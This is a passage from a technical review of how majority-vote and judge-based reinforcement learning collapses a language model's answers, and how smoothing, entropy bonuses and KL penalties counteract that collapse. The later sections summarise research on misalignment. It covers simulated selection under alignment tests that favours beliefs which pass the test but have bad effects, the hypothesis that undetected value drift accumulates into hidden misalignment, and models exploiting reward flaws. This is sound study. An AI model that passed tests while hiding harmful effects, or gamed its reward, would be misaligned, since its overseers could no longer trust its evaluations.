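*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that majority-vote training most affects answers of medium frequency. The study drew 64 samples per question from Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500 and compared each answer's frequency with its correctness. Medium-frequency answers were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, with no clear pattern. Training moves their frequencies toward 0 or 100 percent without adding any information about which answers are right.

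The direction of that movement depends only on which answer is ahead, as *Co-RL* (2026) proves for GRPO with two answers and odd-sized groups. If a separate model supplies the labels, the direction depends on that model's vote instead, so agreement between the two models can still be informative.

*From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on AIME 2024, agreement among its answers rose faster and higher with ordinary majority voting than with a penalty on lost diversity. The penalised run stayed closer to a run trained on correct labels. Some of the agreement under majority voting therefore came from the reward itself rather than from better answers.

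Agreement is least trustworthy on hard questions, because wrong majorities are more common there. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with benchmark difficulty. However, Zuo and colleagues found that training on many questions at once can turn some wrong majorities into right ones, so agreement after training can reflect what the model learned from other questions. The agreement itself doesn't show on which questions this happened.

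### Undoing lock-in

More training of the same kind does not undo lock-in, though a different kind of training might. But under GRPO, even a correct label produces no update until the model samples the correct answer.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, measure how much a correct label would change an update. They calculate a group's advantages twice, once with the majority label and once with the correct one, and take the distance between the two lists. Suppose five of eight samples share a wrong answer. If the other three are right, the distance is 5.7. If only one is right and the other two give different wrong answers, it is 4.9. If none is right, it is 2.8, and the correct label only prevents a harmful update. If all eight samples agree on the wrong answer, the distance is zero.

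In their experiments, correcting the questions with the largest distances improved performance most. Models given correct labels for 20 percent of the questions, chosen by an estimate of this distance, did consistently better than models trained with majority votes alone. These labels arrived throughout training, so the experiments test whether correct labels prevent collapse. No published experiment seems to have first collapsed a model with majority votes and then trained it with an answer key.

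Some wrong majorities recover under majority voting. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained on 128 MATH-500 problems, about half of which started with a wrong majority. In the control runs, 9.9 percent of the wrong majorities became right and 14.7 percent of the right ones became wrong. With a bonus for exploration, the figures were 14.7 and 16.6 percent, respectively. The net loss was about three right majorities without the bonus and one with it. Many of these majorities were probably far from fixed at the start, so the recoveries don't show that lock-in is reversible.

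Fresh data can correct a mistaken answer much faster than a reward can, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't require the model to produce the right answer first. In the model with two answers and a separate logit for each, one supervised step on the correct answer raises its log-odds by 2η(1 − p). With η = 0.1, about 23 such steps raise its probability from 0.0001 to 1 percent, compared with the earlier estimate of about 6,000 steps for an answer key with groups of 64. A real network might need more examples before the correction holds when the question is worded differently.

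A changed judge, like an answer key, can reinforce a correct answer only if the model still gives it. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, a changed judge rescued a correct minority answer, but the change came early, while the model still gave that answer.

Developers can also reload a copy of the model saved before the answer became fixed, an option that natural populations lack. But they first have to notice the problem, and neither full agreement nor high stated confidence would reveal it.

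### Effects carried between training campaigns

Developers often train a model in several campaigns, each starting from the final weights of the previous one. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) studied what carries over from one campaign to the next by training Qwen2.5 models on competitive programming problems in ten campaigns of 20 steps each. An automatic grader checked each program, so the reward did not depend on how common an answer was.

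Performance nevertheless rose and then fell. In one longer, 200-step run, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 25 to 81 percent within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by the end. In the chained runs, each campaign ended about 17 points below its peak, under both REINFORCE and GRPO.

Pass@1 at the end of each campaign stayed near 20 percent along the chain with GRPO but declined with REINFORCE. The final average was 20.7 percent for GRPO and 11.8 percent for REINFORCE. Under REINFORCE, damage from one campaign therefore persisted into the next, even though an accurate reward was available throughout. The lock-in was incomplete, because scores rose again within each campaign before falling.

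Going back to an earlier checkpoint helped. REINFORCE finished at an average of 22.2 percent when each new campaign started from the best checkpoint of the last one and stopped three steps after the point where that checkpoint had appeared. The average covers only three runs, with a confidence interval from 14 to 28 percent. The same rule improved two of three GRPO runs, but the third collapsed in its last campaign and finished at zero.

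Lin's results are a reason not to assume that a correct reward will repair a damaged model. They are weaker evidence about recovery from majority-vote collapse, because the same grader was in use while the damage occurred.

### Values and judges

Losing a minority answer to a mathematics problem matters mainly if that answer was correct. On a moral or political question, a minority view is not necessarily wrong. If a model defends one side of a dilemma 60 percent of the time and the other side 40 percent, full sharpening removes the second view without improving accuracy.

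Training on values often relies on a judge, which may be another model or the model itself, and which can score a rare answer above a common one. With a fixed judge, a value spreads because answers expressing it score well, even if they start in the minority. If the judge is a copy of the model in training, its scoring can change along with the answers, and the process can become self-reinforcing again.

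De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained Gemma-4 4B on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. They asked for an argument about each dilemma from each of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and compared every pair in both orders, and its own judgments of their quality determined the rewards.

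The trained model was more consistent. On ambiguous moral choices, swapping the order of the two options changed its verdict in 6.6 percent of cases, down from 14.3 percent. By other measures its judgement did not improve:

- It sided with whoever told the story, whichever side that was, in 44.0 percent of cases, compared with 45.3 percent before.
- It accepted the user's framing of a problem in 7.5 percent of cases, up from 5.2 percent.
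- Its accuracy in matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

An answer that stays the same after reordering can therefore still follow whatever premise the user supplies. The training also made the model's style more commanding, with "must" and "should" appearing more often, but its answers did not settle on one ethical school. Its use of Kantian vocabulary even fell when the prompt asked for a Kantian argument. Each version had only one run, though two variants of the training showed the same pattern.

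*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) is the closest experiment to an agreement reward on moral questions, though it used a different kind of training. Models labelled moral statements as true or false without human help. The method searched for a set of labels in which each label was easy to predict from all the others and no two contradicted each other. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 65 to 86 percent on everyday moral judgements, but only from 52 to 60 percent on utilitarian comparisons.

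"Accuracy" here means agreement with human labels, and one of the two main benchmarks leaves out statements on which its raters disagreed. The results therefore can't show what happens to minority views. No published experiment appears to have applied majority-vote reinforcement learning to moral or political questions.

### The Price and breeder's equations

With a judge, the natural quantity to follow is the average of a trait, such as willingness to take risks, instead of the probability of one answer. The Price equation describes how selection changes such an average:

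Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × δ) / w̄.

Here z is an individual's trait value, w is its number of offspring, and δ is the difference between the offspring's trait and the parent's. Bars denote population averages. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes in the trait between parent and offspring.

Suppose a model writes six answers with riskiness scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and a judge keeps the 0.9 and one of the 0.5s as training data. If each kept answer counts as three offspring and each discarded one as none, w̄ is 1. The first term is then the average of the kept answers (0.7) minus the average of all six (0.5), or 0.2. If the model's answers average 0.65 after training, the second term is 0.65 − 0.7 = −0.05.

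Breeders call the first difference the selection differential, S. The breeder's equation predicts the response R, the change in the next generation's average, as

R = h² × S,

where h² is heritability, the fraction of the selected difference that reaches the offspring. In the example it is 0.15/0.2, or 0.75.

We can also forecast the selection differential before the judge chooses. It is roughly the product of the standard deviation of the candidates' trait scores, the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait, and how far above average the judge scores the kept answers, in standard deviations. For the best two of six, the last factor is about 0.95 if the scores follow a bell curve, which is close enough to 1 to leave out. In the example, a standard deviation of 0.26 and a correlation of 0.8 give a forecast of 0.21, close to the actual 0.2.

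### Forecasting values in a judging loop

In July 2026, a researcher used this approach in a five-week project to forecast how a model's values change. Fine-tuning first made the models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, either favour risky gambles or tend to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers per prompt, a judge compared each with an alternative answer, and the two answers the judge preferred became training data for the next round.

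The researcher measured the value on separate prompts between rounds. For gambling, the measure was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky option. For insecure code, it was the original model's rating, from 0 to 1, of the trained model's description of its own coding habits.

The simplest forecast set the value after training equal to the average of the kept answers, which assumes a heritability of 1. Over 340 rounds, its average error was 0.081, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. The standard deviation times the correlation, both measured before selection, explained about 80 percent of the variation in the selection differential.

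First-round measurements also predicted the final value of a run, with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1. Assuming no change gave an average error of 0.431, though this is a weak baseline for runs in which selection moved the value a long way. An error of 0.118 is still small enough to distinguish a large rise from a large fall. Most of the change came in the first few rounds.

Two interventions tested whether these quantities could steer a value:

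- In one run, the candidates had become nearly identical and the value was stuck. When the researcher added answers from the original model, the judge could move the value again. In genetic terms, this is migration.
- In another run, risk-taking had climbed almost to the maximum. Replacing the judge with a rule that always preferred the less risky answer reversed the climb.

Each intervention was a single experiment, but the results fit the formula, in which a judge has no effect if the candidates do not vary. Some variation remained in the second run, so a new judge could still reverse it. The first run needed new variation before its judge could have any effect.

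Most of the forecast error arose because the judge's correlation with the value changed during a run. In some sets of runs that differed only in their random seeds, this change made the value rise in some runs and fall in others, and first-round measurements couldn't predict which. The experiments were also short and covered only two model families and two traits.

The experiments used filtered fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a few selected answers. Discarded answers were left out of the training data, whereas majority-vote reinforcement learning with GRPO would have given them a negative advantage. The forecasts may therefore not carry over to majority-vote training.

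### Beliefs under repeated alignment tests

Selection can also act on whole models, if developers build each generation from the models that did best on safety tests. Eicher (2026) simulated this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, without training any language models. Each simulated model is a set of beliefs, and each belief has one number for how good it looks on the test and another for how good its effects really are. Models that score higher on the test leave more copies.

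A belief counts as deceptive if it looks good but has bad effects. No intention to deceive is involved. If the two numbers follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the initial share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

The starting share of deceptive beliefs is 25 percent when test results are unrelated to real effects (ρ = 0), 10 percent at ρ = 0.8, and zero with a perfect test (ρ = 1). At ρ = 0, selection raised the average share to 35 percent, because it kept beliefs that did well on the test and removed those that did badly, regardless of their real effects. Stronger selection made the population settle sooner but hardly changed its final state.

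In a second version, beliefs came from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. Eicher reports that when 10 percent of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 32 percent ended up deceptive, and calls this troubling. But the 32 percent also includes beliefs from the neutral cluster that happen to look good and have slightly bad effects, while the 10 percent does not, so the rise is smaller than it appears.

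Later versions added tests that change over time and mutation, which swaps in new beliefs at random. Targeting common deceptive beliefs with new questions lowered the models' real value when it was the only change. Combining mutation, changing tests and an evaluator that gradually became more accurate reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 9 percentage points without lowering test scores.

The simulation assumes that beliefs are separate items with fixed effects, that every model holds the same number of them, and that all evaluators are alike. Under these assumptions, a population can fix on beliefs that merely pass the test. How often this happens with real models depends on how closely test results correlate with real effects, which the simulation takes as given.

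### Loops between users and models

Human answers can bring lost views back into a model only if people still hold those views independently of the model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that people may lose this independence. A model learns from its users and repeats their views to them. The users then treat the repetition as new evidence, and the model learns from them again. This lock-in concerns the beliefs of a whole population rather than one model's answer distribution.

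In their mathematical version, one model and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number. Each user makes noisy observations, which keep arriving at a steady rate. The model gives weight λ₁ to each user's belief, and each user gives weight λ₂ to the model's. After one trip from users to model and back, old evidence returns with its weight multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If the number of users multiplied by the two weights is below 1, the feedback fades and everyone's beliefs approach the truth. If it is above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially while new observations add only a constant amount, so early errors dominate and the population becomes certain of a false value. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4.

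That threshold may be harder to cross than it looks. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to each source as a group grows. The model also assumes that no user notices the double counting. Fact-checking and sources of knowledge that don't pass through users would work against lock-in.

They also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, on four topics from a debating forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority that summarised their own views, then revised their opinions. Opinions on all four topics converged toward one extreme. Since the same language model played the authority and every person, some of the convergence may come from the model's own tendencies.

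The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 838,000 conversations on a site that gave access to ChatGPT, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over a year, this variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of the three version changes with enough data to analyse. When they followed individual users, all six measures of diversity declined, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They say they are not certain what caused the drops. Even a clear drop would not show that the new versions had learned from users' earlier views and passed them on.

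### Change during deployment

Values might also change after training, for example in an AI agent with a long-term memory. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine the "Alignment Drift Hypothesis", that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications. They use "drift" to mean any gradual change, not only sampling noise.

The argument combines random change with selection. Each modification may shift an agent's values slightly. Developers correct the shifts that their tests detect, but undetected shifts accumulate. Selecting for good test results therefore also selects for misalignment that the tests miss.

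In a simulation of 10,000 agents, the share of aligned agents fell only logarithmically with the number of steps. Agents whose values changed quickly were also caught quickly, which left a more stable population. If few agents were stable at the start, more misalignment built up before the decline slowed.

Clymer and colleagues guess that their own hypothesis, that random change could lead models to hidden misalignment, is either wrong or unimportant in practice. Hidden misalignment is a very specific condition, so random change would not obviously lead there. The hypothesis must also assume that far more hidden misaligned states exist than aligned ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model not trained for honesty or harmlessness, still reasoned in mostly benign ways. In the group's small experiment, repeated fine-tuning hardly changed one model, while another became more misaligned and then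 less so.

A commenter on their post also objects that random damage to a fine-tuned model should mostly weaken the fine-tuning, so the model would revert toward its base model, the version trained only to predict text. This might produce incoherent bad behaviour but probably not a consistent harmful goal. Reversion would also tend to restore variety, since base models usually give more diverse answers, as in the Olmo 3 measurements.

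The objection applies only to undirected change. A majority vote or a judge pushes answers in a consistent direction, and a base model's tendencies do not necessarily prevent this. The commenter makes a similar distinction, arguing that if reinforcement learning on task completion makes a model behave badly, the cause is training toward a goal other than alignment, which should not be called "drift".

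## Smoothing, entropy bonuses and KL penalties

Mutation stops a gene variant from disappearing permanently, even when selection works against it. In training, a term in the reward or the loss can play the same role by continually pushing probability back toward the answers that are losing it. One answer still takes over if this term is too weak, and the model ends up guessing at random if it is too strong. Jaeho Hwang and Uiwon Hwang worked out the required strength in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, mostly for a single question with a separate logit for each answer.

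### Smoothing toward equal probabilities

The simplest term of this kind pulls each of the n possible answers toward a probability of 1/n. Under an agreement reward, the average change in the logit of answer a per step, divided by η, is then

p(a) × (p(a) − Σ p(b)²) + c × (1/n − p(a)).

The first part is the mean flow toward common answers. The second part lowers the logit of any answer whose probability is above 1/n and raises the logits of the others. The coefficient c sets the strength of this effect.

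Suppose one answer leads with probability M and the others share the rest equally. The mean flow raises the leader's logit at the rate M(1 − M)(nM − 1)/(n − 1), and smoothing lowers it at the rate c(nM − 1)/n. The two cancel when

c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M).

The leading answer becomes less likely with a larger c and more likely with a smaller one. The table lists the coefficient needed to stop the leading answer from becoming more likely when there are ten answers.

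| Leader's starting probability | Coefficient needed |
|---|---|
| just above 10% | 0.10 |
| 15% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.23 |
| 40% | 0.27 |
| 50% or more | 0.28 |

Prevention therefore requires the least smoothing early on. The product M(1 − M), and with it the smoothing required, grows until the leader has half the probability. After that, the requirement stays at its maximum, because smoothing has to bring the leader back past the halfway point, where the opposing force is strongest.

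The smallest and largest values in the table separate three regimes. When c is below 1/n, the only stable states are collapsed ones, where one answer has more than half the probability. From almost every start, the answer that was most common at first ends up in the lead. When c is above n/(4(n − 1)), only the even spread is stable. Between these two values, the outcome depends on the starting distribution. With ten answers and c = 0.2, a leader that starts below 24 percent falls back to 10 percent, and one that starts above 24 percent grows to 76 percent. The leading answer reaches 95 percent, the usual threshold for fixation, only when c is about 0.05 or less.

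The gap between the boundaries widens as the number of answers grows. With 100 answers, the boundaries are 0.01 and 0.25, so undoing a collapse takes about 25 times as much smoothing as preventing one when the answers start out nearly equally likely.

Smoothing strong enough to guarantee prevention can make wrong answers as likely as the correct one. The Australian question has four answers, so its boundaries are 0.25 and 0.33. At c = 0.35, every city ends at 25 percent, so Canberra survives but falls from its initial 35 percent.

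Under the natural gradient, smoothing is exactly equivalent to mutation in which each gene copy turns into a random type at rate c. The ordinary gradient applies the same push to the logits instead. Hwang and Hwang prove that both versions have the same equilibria and that the same ones are stable.

The learning rate η multiplies both parts of the update, so changing it doesn't move the boundaries. The learning rate does matter if the smoothing happens outside the loss, for example if a program mixes a uniform distribution into the policy with weight ε after each step. Halving η then weakens selection but not the mixing, so the threshold depends on ε/η. Geneticists likewise compare a mutation rate with the strength of selection.

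A majority-vote reward needs more smoothing than a reward for pairwise agreement, because voting amplifies small leads. With ten possible answers and groups of 16, the boundaries are 0.36 and 0.77 for the majority vote, compared with 0.09 and 0.24 for pairwise agreement. Groups of 64 raise the majority-vote boundaries to 0.62 and 1.29, since the leading answer wins a larger vote more reliably. The majority-vote figures come from exact calculations for states in which one answer leads and the rest are equally likely, and they have not been proved for other states.

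An entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of the distribution's entropy to the objective, also produces three regimes under an agreement reward. With 16 answers, the boundaries between the regimes are 0.06 and 0.19, compared with 0.06 and 0.27 for smoothing. Under a majority vote with ten answers and groups of 16, the boundaries for the entropy bonus are 0.36 and 0.55.

### Bonuses before and after GRPO's division

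Smoothing toward 1/n requires a fixed list of answers, which a free-form mathematics question doesn't have. A bonus based on the answer counts in each group of samples doesn't need such a list. If N of the G samples in a group share an answer, each gets a bonus of c × ln(G/N), which is larger for rarer answers.

Close to collapse, nearly every group that still changes the model contains G − 1 samples of the leading answer and one other. In a group of 16, the leader's samples each score 1 + 0.065c and the lone sample scores 2.773c, so the lone sample scores higher when 2.708c > 1, or c > 0.37. In a group of 64, the scores are 1 + 0.016c and 4.159c, and c must exceed 0.24. The general threshold is 1/ln(G − 1). It falls as groups grow because a lone answer is a smaller share of a larger group and so gets a larger bonus, while the reward for winning the vote stays at 1.

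This calculation assumes that the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the group of 16, the standard deviation of the vote rewards is only 0.24, so the division makes the vote about four times as strong. A bonus added after the division is not scaled up. This disadvantage is smaller while the answers are still varied, because the standard deviation is larger, so preventing a collapse takes a smaller bonus than reversing one.

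| Placement and purpose | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the division, to prevent or undo collapse | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| After the division, to prevent collapse with ten answers | 1.07 | 0.78 |
| After the division, to prevent collapse with free-form answers | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| After the division, to undo collapse | 1.53 | 1.95 |

A bonus added after the division therefore needs a coefficient two to three times as large for prevention and four to eight times as large for reversal. Entropy terms and KL penalties in GRPO's loss also bypass the division.

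A bonus added before the division by the standard deviation works almost like a switch. When a group contains only two different scores, the division removes the size of the gap between them and keeps only its direction. With two possible answers, a coefficient just below the threshold therefore has no effect.

When the coefficient c is just above the threshold, the leading answer stays ahead and the distribution does not become flat. With ten answers, groups of 64 and c = 0.30, the leading answer should settle at about 82 percent. Much larger coefficients eliminate agreement altogether. For free-form answers, once c exceeds 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, even two matching samples score less than samples that match nothing, so the model spreads over unrelated answers.

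These thresholds can fail when some responses have no extractable answer. The original TTRL code gives such responses a reward of 0 and counts them in the group, so when a group contains one of them and G − 1 samples of the leading answer, the update raises the leading answer's probability. If a fixed share of responses had no extractable answer, collapse would remain stable under the ordinary gradient no matter how large the bonus was.

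### Sampling temperature

Sampling at temperature τ divides every logit by τ before the model draws its answers. Raising τ flattens the sampled distribution and slows its collapse, but doesn't prevent it. The distribution follows the same equation as at τ = 1, slowed by a factor of τ², because the gradient with respect to the original logits is 1/τ as large and each change in a logit has 1/τ of the effect on the samples. Starting from the same sampled distribution, collapse takes four times as long at τ = 2 as at τ = 1.

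A higher sampling temperature can also speed up fixation, as measured on the model's ordinary distribution (τ = 1). In one set of simulations, the leading answer took 950 steps to reach 99.9 percent when training at τ = 1, and 100 steps at τ = 2. This is probably because flatter sampling keeps the losing answers in the groups, so updates continue to push them down. Hwang and Hwang ran 64 simulations with temperatures from 0.6 to 2, and 62 of them collapsed onto the same answer.

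Changing the temperature shouldn't help a close runner-up either. Under the lock-in law of Hwang and colleagues, the runner-up's chance of winning depends on the initial gap divided by the noise. With plain gradient steps, a temperature of τ divides both by τ, so the ratio stays the same.

### Tests in three settings

Hwang and Hwang began with a small network that chooses among 256 ordered actions, like those of a robot arm, and used smoothing that spread probability to neighbouring actions. The predicted boundaries were smoothing coefficients of 0.143 and 0.283. Between 0.20 and 0.26, networks that started with varied behaviour kept it, while most that started collapsed stayed that way. Changing the learning rate by up to a factor of ten moved the threshold for preventing collapse by at most 9 percent. A coefficient of 0.16 prevented collapse with plain gradient steps, but the AdamW optimiser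 needed 0.20. AdamW's steps stay large even when the gradient is mostly noise, and they could carry the network out of a varied state that was only weakly stable.

The next test used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, with an agreement reward and groups of 16. Slowly increasing the smoothing from a collapsed start returned the model to varied answers at a coefficient of 0.243 in three runs and 0.240 in a fourth, against a prediction of 0.243. Slowly reducing it from a varied start caused collapse at 0.10 to 0.12, somewhat above the predicted lower boundary of 0.09. Between these two thresholds, the model therefore gave varied or collapsed answers depending on which state it started in.

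They also tested the bonus for rare answers on these questions, with majority voting and groups of 8 to 64. On both sides of the division, every run that started from varied answers collapsed at 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none did at about 1.2 times. However, the 64 questions shared weights and mostly settled on the same letter, so each run is closer to one observation than to 64.

The last setting was free-form mathematics, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 128 MATH-500 problems and groups of 8. The predicted threshold was 0.51 before the division and 1.38 after it. The table gives results in percent after 200 steps. "Collapsed" is the share of problems on which one answer made up at least 95 percent of the samples. It excludes problems that started near that level or had too few usable answers. For the last column, a separate model that scores reasoning steps picked one of 32 samples.

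| Training | Collapsed | pass@1 | pass@32 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.4 | 81.6 | 60.3 |
| Majority vote | 72.5 | 48.1 | 56.1 | 52.6 |
| With bonus of 0.6 before the division | 0.6 | 36.5 | 71.0 | 56.9 |
| With bonus of 0.6 after the division | 71.7 | 48.7 | 57.2 | 52.8 |

The same coefficient prevented collapse when applied before the division but had no useful effect when applied after it. In runs at other strengths, the threshold fell between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, consistent with the predictions.

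The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples than plain majority voting, but lost nearly all of plain voting's gain in pass@1. Compared with no training, it raised pass@1 by one point and lowered pass@32 by almost 11 points. Selection with the scoring model also worked better on the untrained model's samples than on those of any trained model. Solutions became longer, averaging about 1,100 tokens compared with 780 under plain voting. These results may make training look worse than usual, because Hwang and Hwang chose the problems so that about half started with a wrong majority answer.

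With a stronger bonus of 0.8 before the division, pass@1 fell to 24.3 percent in two runs, and in a third run the model stopped giving usable answers.

### Equal treatment and wrong majorities

None of the terms so far can correct a wrong majority on average. Hwang and Hwang prove this for any training rule under which swapping the labels of two answers only swaps their outcomes. To overtake the leader, another answer would first have to tie with it. But two tied answers receive identical updates, so they stay tied, and by the same equation they must have been tied at every earlier time. An answer that starts behind can therefore approach the leader but never reach it.

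Smoothing, entropy bonuses and bonuses for rare answers all satisfy this condition. They determine whether the model settles on one answer and how firmly, while the starting distribution determines which answer it is. The proof covers only the average update for one question, so random variation in the votes and weights shared between questions can still change the order. The slightly higher rate of recovery from wrong majorities with the bonus, mentioned earlier, could be chance (p = 0.08).

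Correcting a wrong majority requires a signal based on an answer's content rather than its frequency, and the step-scoring model supplied one. On problems that began with a wrong majority, it picked a correct answer 21 percent of the time after training with the bonus and 15 percent after training without it. The bonus thus preserved more alternatives for the scoring model to choose from.

### The KL penalty as a pull toward the reference model

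A KL penalty treats answers differently, because it pulls each one toward its probability in the reference model. When GRPO differentiates its usual estimate of the divergence, the average push on the logit of answer a is

β × (p_ref(a) − p(a)).

This is the smoothing term with p_ref(a) in place of 1/n. In genetic terms, mutation now produces types in the same proportions as the reference model. If the reference is the starting model, it has the same wrong majority answers, so the penalty doesn't help a correct minority answer overtake them.

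The original TTRL setup uses β = 0.001. Hwang and Hwang point out that this is more than 300 times smaller than the lower boundary for smoothing under a majority vote. The comparison is rough because real penalties act on tokens and the reference proportions are uneven, but it is consistent with the results of He and colleagues, whose runs declined at every KL setting they tried.

Theorists usually study a slightly different penalty. The textbook divergence KL(π, π_ref), called reverse KL, averages over the current model's answers. The push above is the gradient of forward KL, which averages over the reference model's answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, mention that GRPO may use forward KL by accident. For a fixed reward R, the best policy under reverse KL is the one given earlier, proportional to π_ref(y)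 × exp(R(y)/β). Under forward KL it is

π(y) = β × π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The choice between reverse and forward KL affects how much probability the losing answers keep. In the earlier example, with a leader at 60 percent and β = 0.04, reverse KL left the other answers with about 1 in 100 billion. If the leader always wins the vote and GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, forward KL leaves them with 1.6 percent at the same β, or 0.04 percent at β = 0.001. The leader passes the 95 percent threshold in all three cases.

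*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that a KL penalty or entropy bonus prevents mode collapse, the concentration of probability on one kind of answer. The proof shows that every answer keeps a probability above zero. An answer with a probability of 1 in 100 billion meets that condition, but the model would almost never produce it.

The proof also assumes a fixed reward, which gives a single optimum regardless of the starting distribution. An agreement reward changes with the answer distribution, so the starting distribution can decide the outcome. Even a strong penalty allows some concentration. If two answers start at 60 and 40 percent under a reward for pairwise agreement, the leading answer can rise to 68 percent with a reverse-KL coefficient of 1 and to 99 percent with a coefficient of 0.25.

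Reducing the KL penalty does not reliably increase diversity. In its survey of training with verifiable rewards, *SAGE* (2026) reports that weaker or altered penalties can raise pass@k, but often make training unstable, lower pass@1 or lead models to exploit flaws in the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse, so its strength needs careful tuning.

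### Objectives with a concentrated optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues asked what a perfectly trained model would look like under the usual objective. From the reverse-KL formula, the log-odds of any two responses at the optimum are

ln(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = ln(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β.

If the rewards differ, a small β can turn a slight difference in reward into a very large difference in probability, and an entropy bonus has the same problem. For example, if two responses are equally probable in the reference model and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, β = 0.001 makes the first e^100 times as probable as the second, a factor of more than 10^43.

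If the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the responses keep their reference ratio. Lowering β doesn't change this.

When a rarer response has a higher reward, β determines which response the optimised model prefers. In one of their examples, the more common response had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while the rarer one had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the preference switches at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In their simulation, the optimised model preferred the more common response at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10.

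Other researchers attribute the loss of diversity to the type of divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that reverse KL makes current methods tend to settle on one kind of solution, while forward KL would cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this contrast comes from fitting simple shapes, such as a single bell curve, to complicated distributions. A bell curve can't match two separate peaks, so the divergence determines whether it fits one or spreads across both. A language model can represent both peaks, so either divergence leads it to the target distribution if training succeeds. A forward KL penalty also keeps equally rewarded responses in the same ratio as in the reference model, as its formula above shows.

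### Preserved proportions and apparent collapse

Dang and colleagues prove that a KL penalty keeps good answers in their starting proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis gives the same ratios, although the title of their paper seems to contradict the theorem. The two groups define diversity differently. Dang and colleagues compare the trained model with the starting model, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward response to have a high probability.

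In the earlier example of two primes, 23 and 29 kept their 2:1 ratio, which few people would call a collapse. If 23 started at 40 percent and 29 at 0.01 percent, 23 would end with 99.98 percent. The objective would have failed by GX-Chen and colleagues' standard, but 29's share of the correct answers was just as small before training. So when rewards are equal, "designed to mode collapse" means that the objective preserves an existing imbalance, whereas with unequal rewards and a small β the objective creates one.

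Neither result explains why real training narrows the correct answers further. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes the same puzzle. The path of training accounts for at least part of the difference. Without a penalty, the mean flow favours the correct answer that starts with the highest probability, and *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) proves that this answer's probability tends to one in the long run.

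The penalty preserves proportions in the long run, but a weak one acts too slowly to restore them within an ordinary training run. Suppose training with an answer key has pushed the ratio of 23 to 29 from 2:1 to 8:1. With separate logits, η = 0.1 and no division by the standard deviation, GRPO's KL term would need about 800 steps to bring the ratio back to 4:1 at β = 0.04, and about 33,000 steps at β = 0.001.

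### Rescaling the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the reward so that the optimum itself is even. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), leaves responses below a quality threshold alone. Among those above it, the response most probable in the reference model becomes the anchor z, and every other good response y receives the reward

R(z) + β × (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)).

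The extra reward exactly cancels y's disadvantage in the reference model. If 23 starts at 40 percent and 29 at 20 percent, then with β = 0.04 the reward for 29 rises from 1 to 1.028, and the two primes are equally probable at the optimum. A correct answer 4,000 times rarer than the anchor would need a reward of 1.33. In practice the method picks the anchor from the sampled batch, so it does not directly help a correct answer that is never sampled.

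The published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), reports that the rescaling improved diversity and performance in language models and in chemical language models, which generate molecules. The rescaling worked with either type of KL penalty, and neither penalty worked without it.

Long responses complicate the idea of an even optimum. The formula applies to whole responses, so two solutions that use the same method but different wording count as separate targets. It would also raise the probability of a correct solution that is rare only because it is rambling or oddly phrased.

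Rescaling also requires a reward that gives high scores to several good answers. A majority-vote reward gives credit to only one answer per group, so no competing answer passes the threshold. MARA could even out the probabilities of different solutions that lead to the majority answer, but it would not help a correct answer that did not win the vote.

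## Rewards for rare answers and evidence from outside the model

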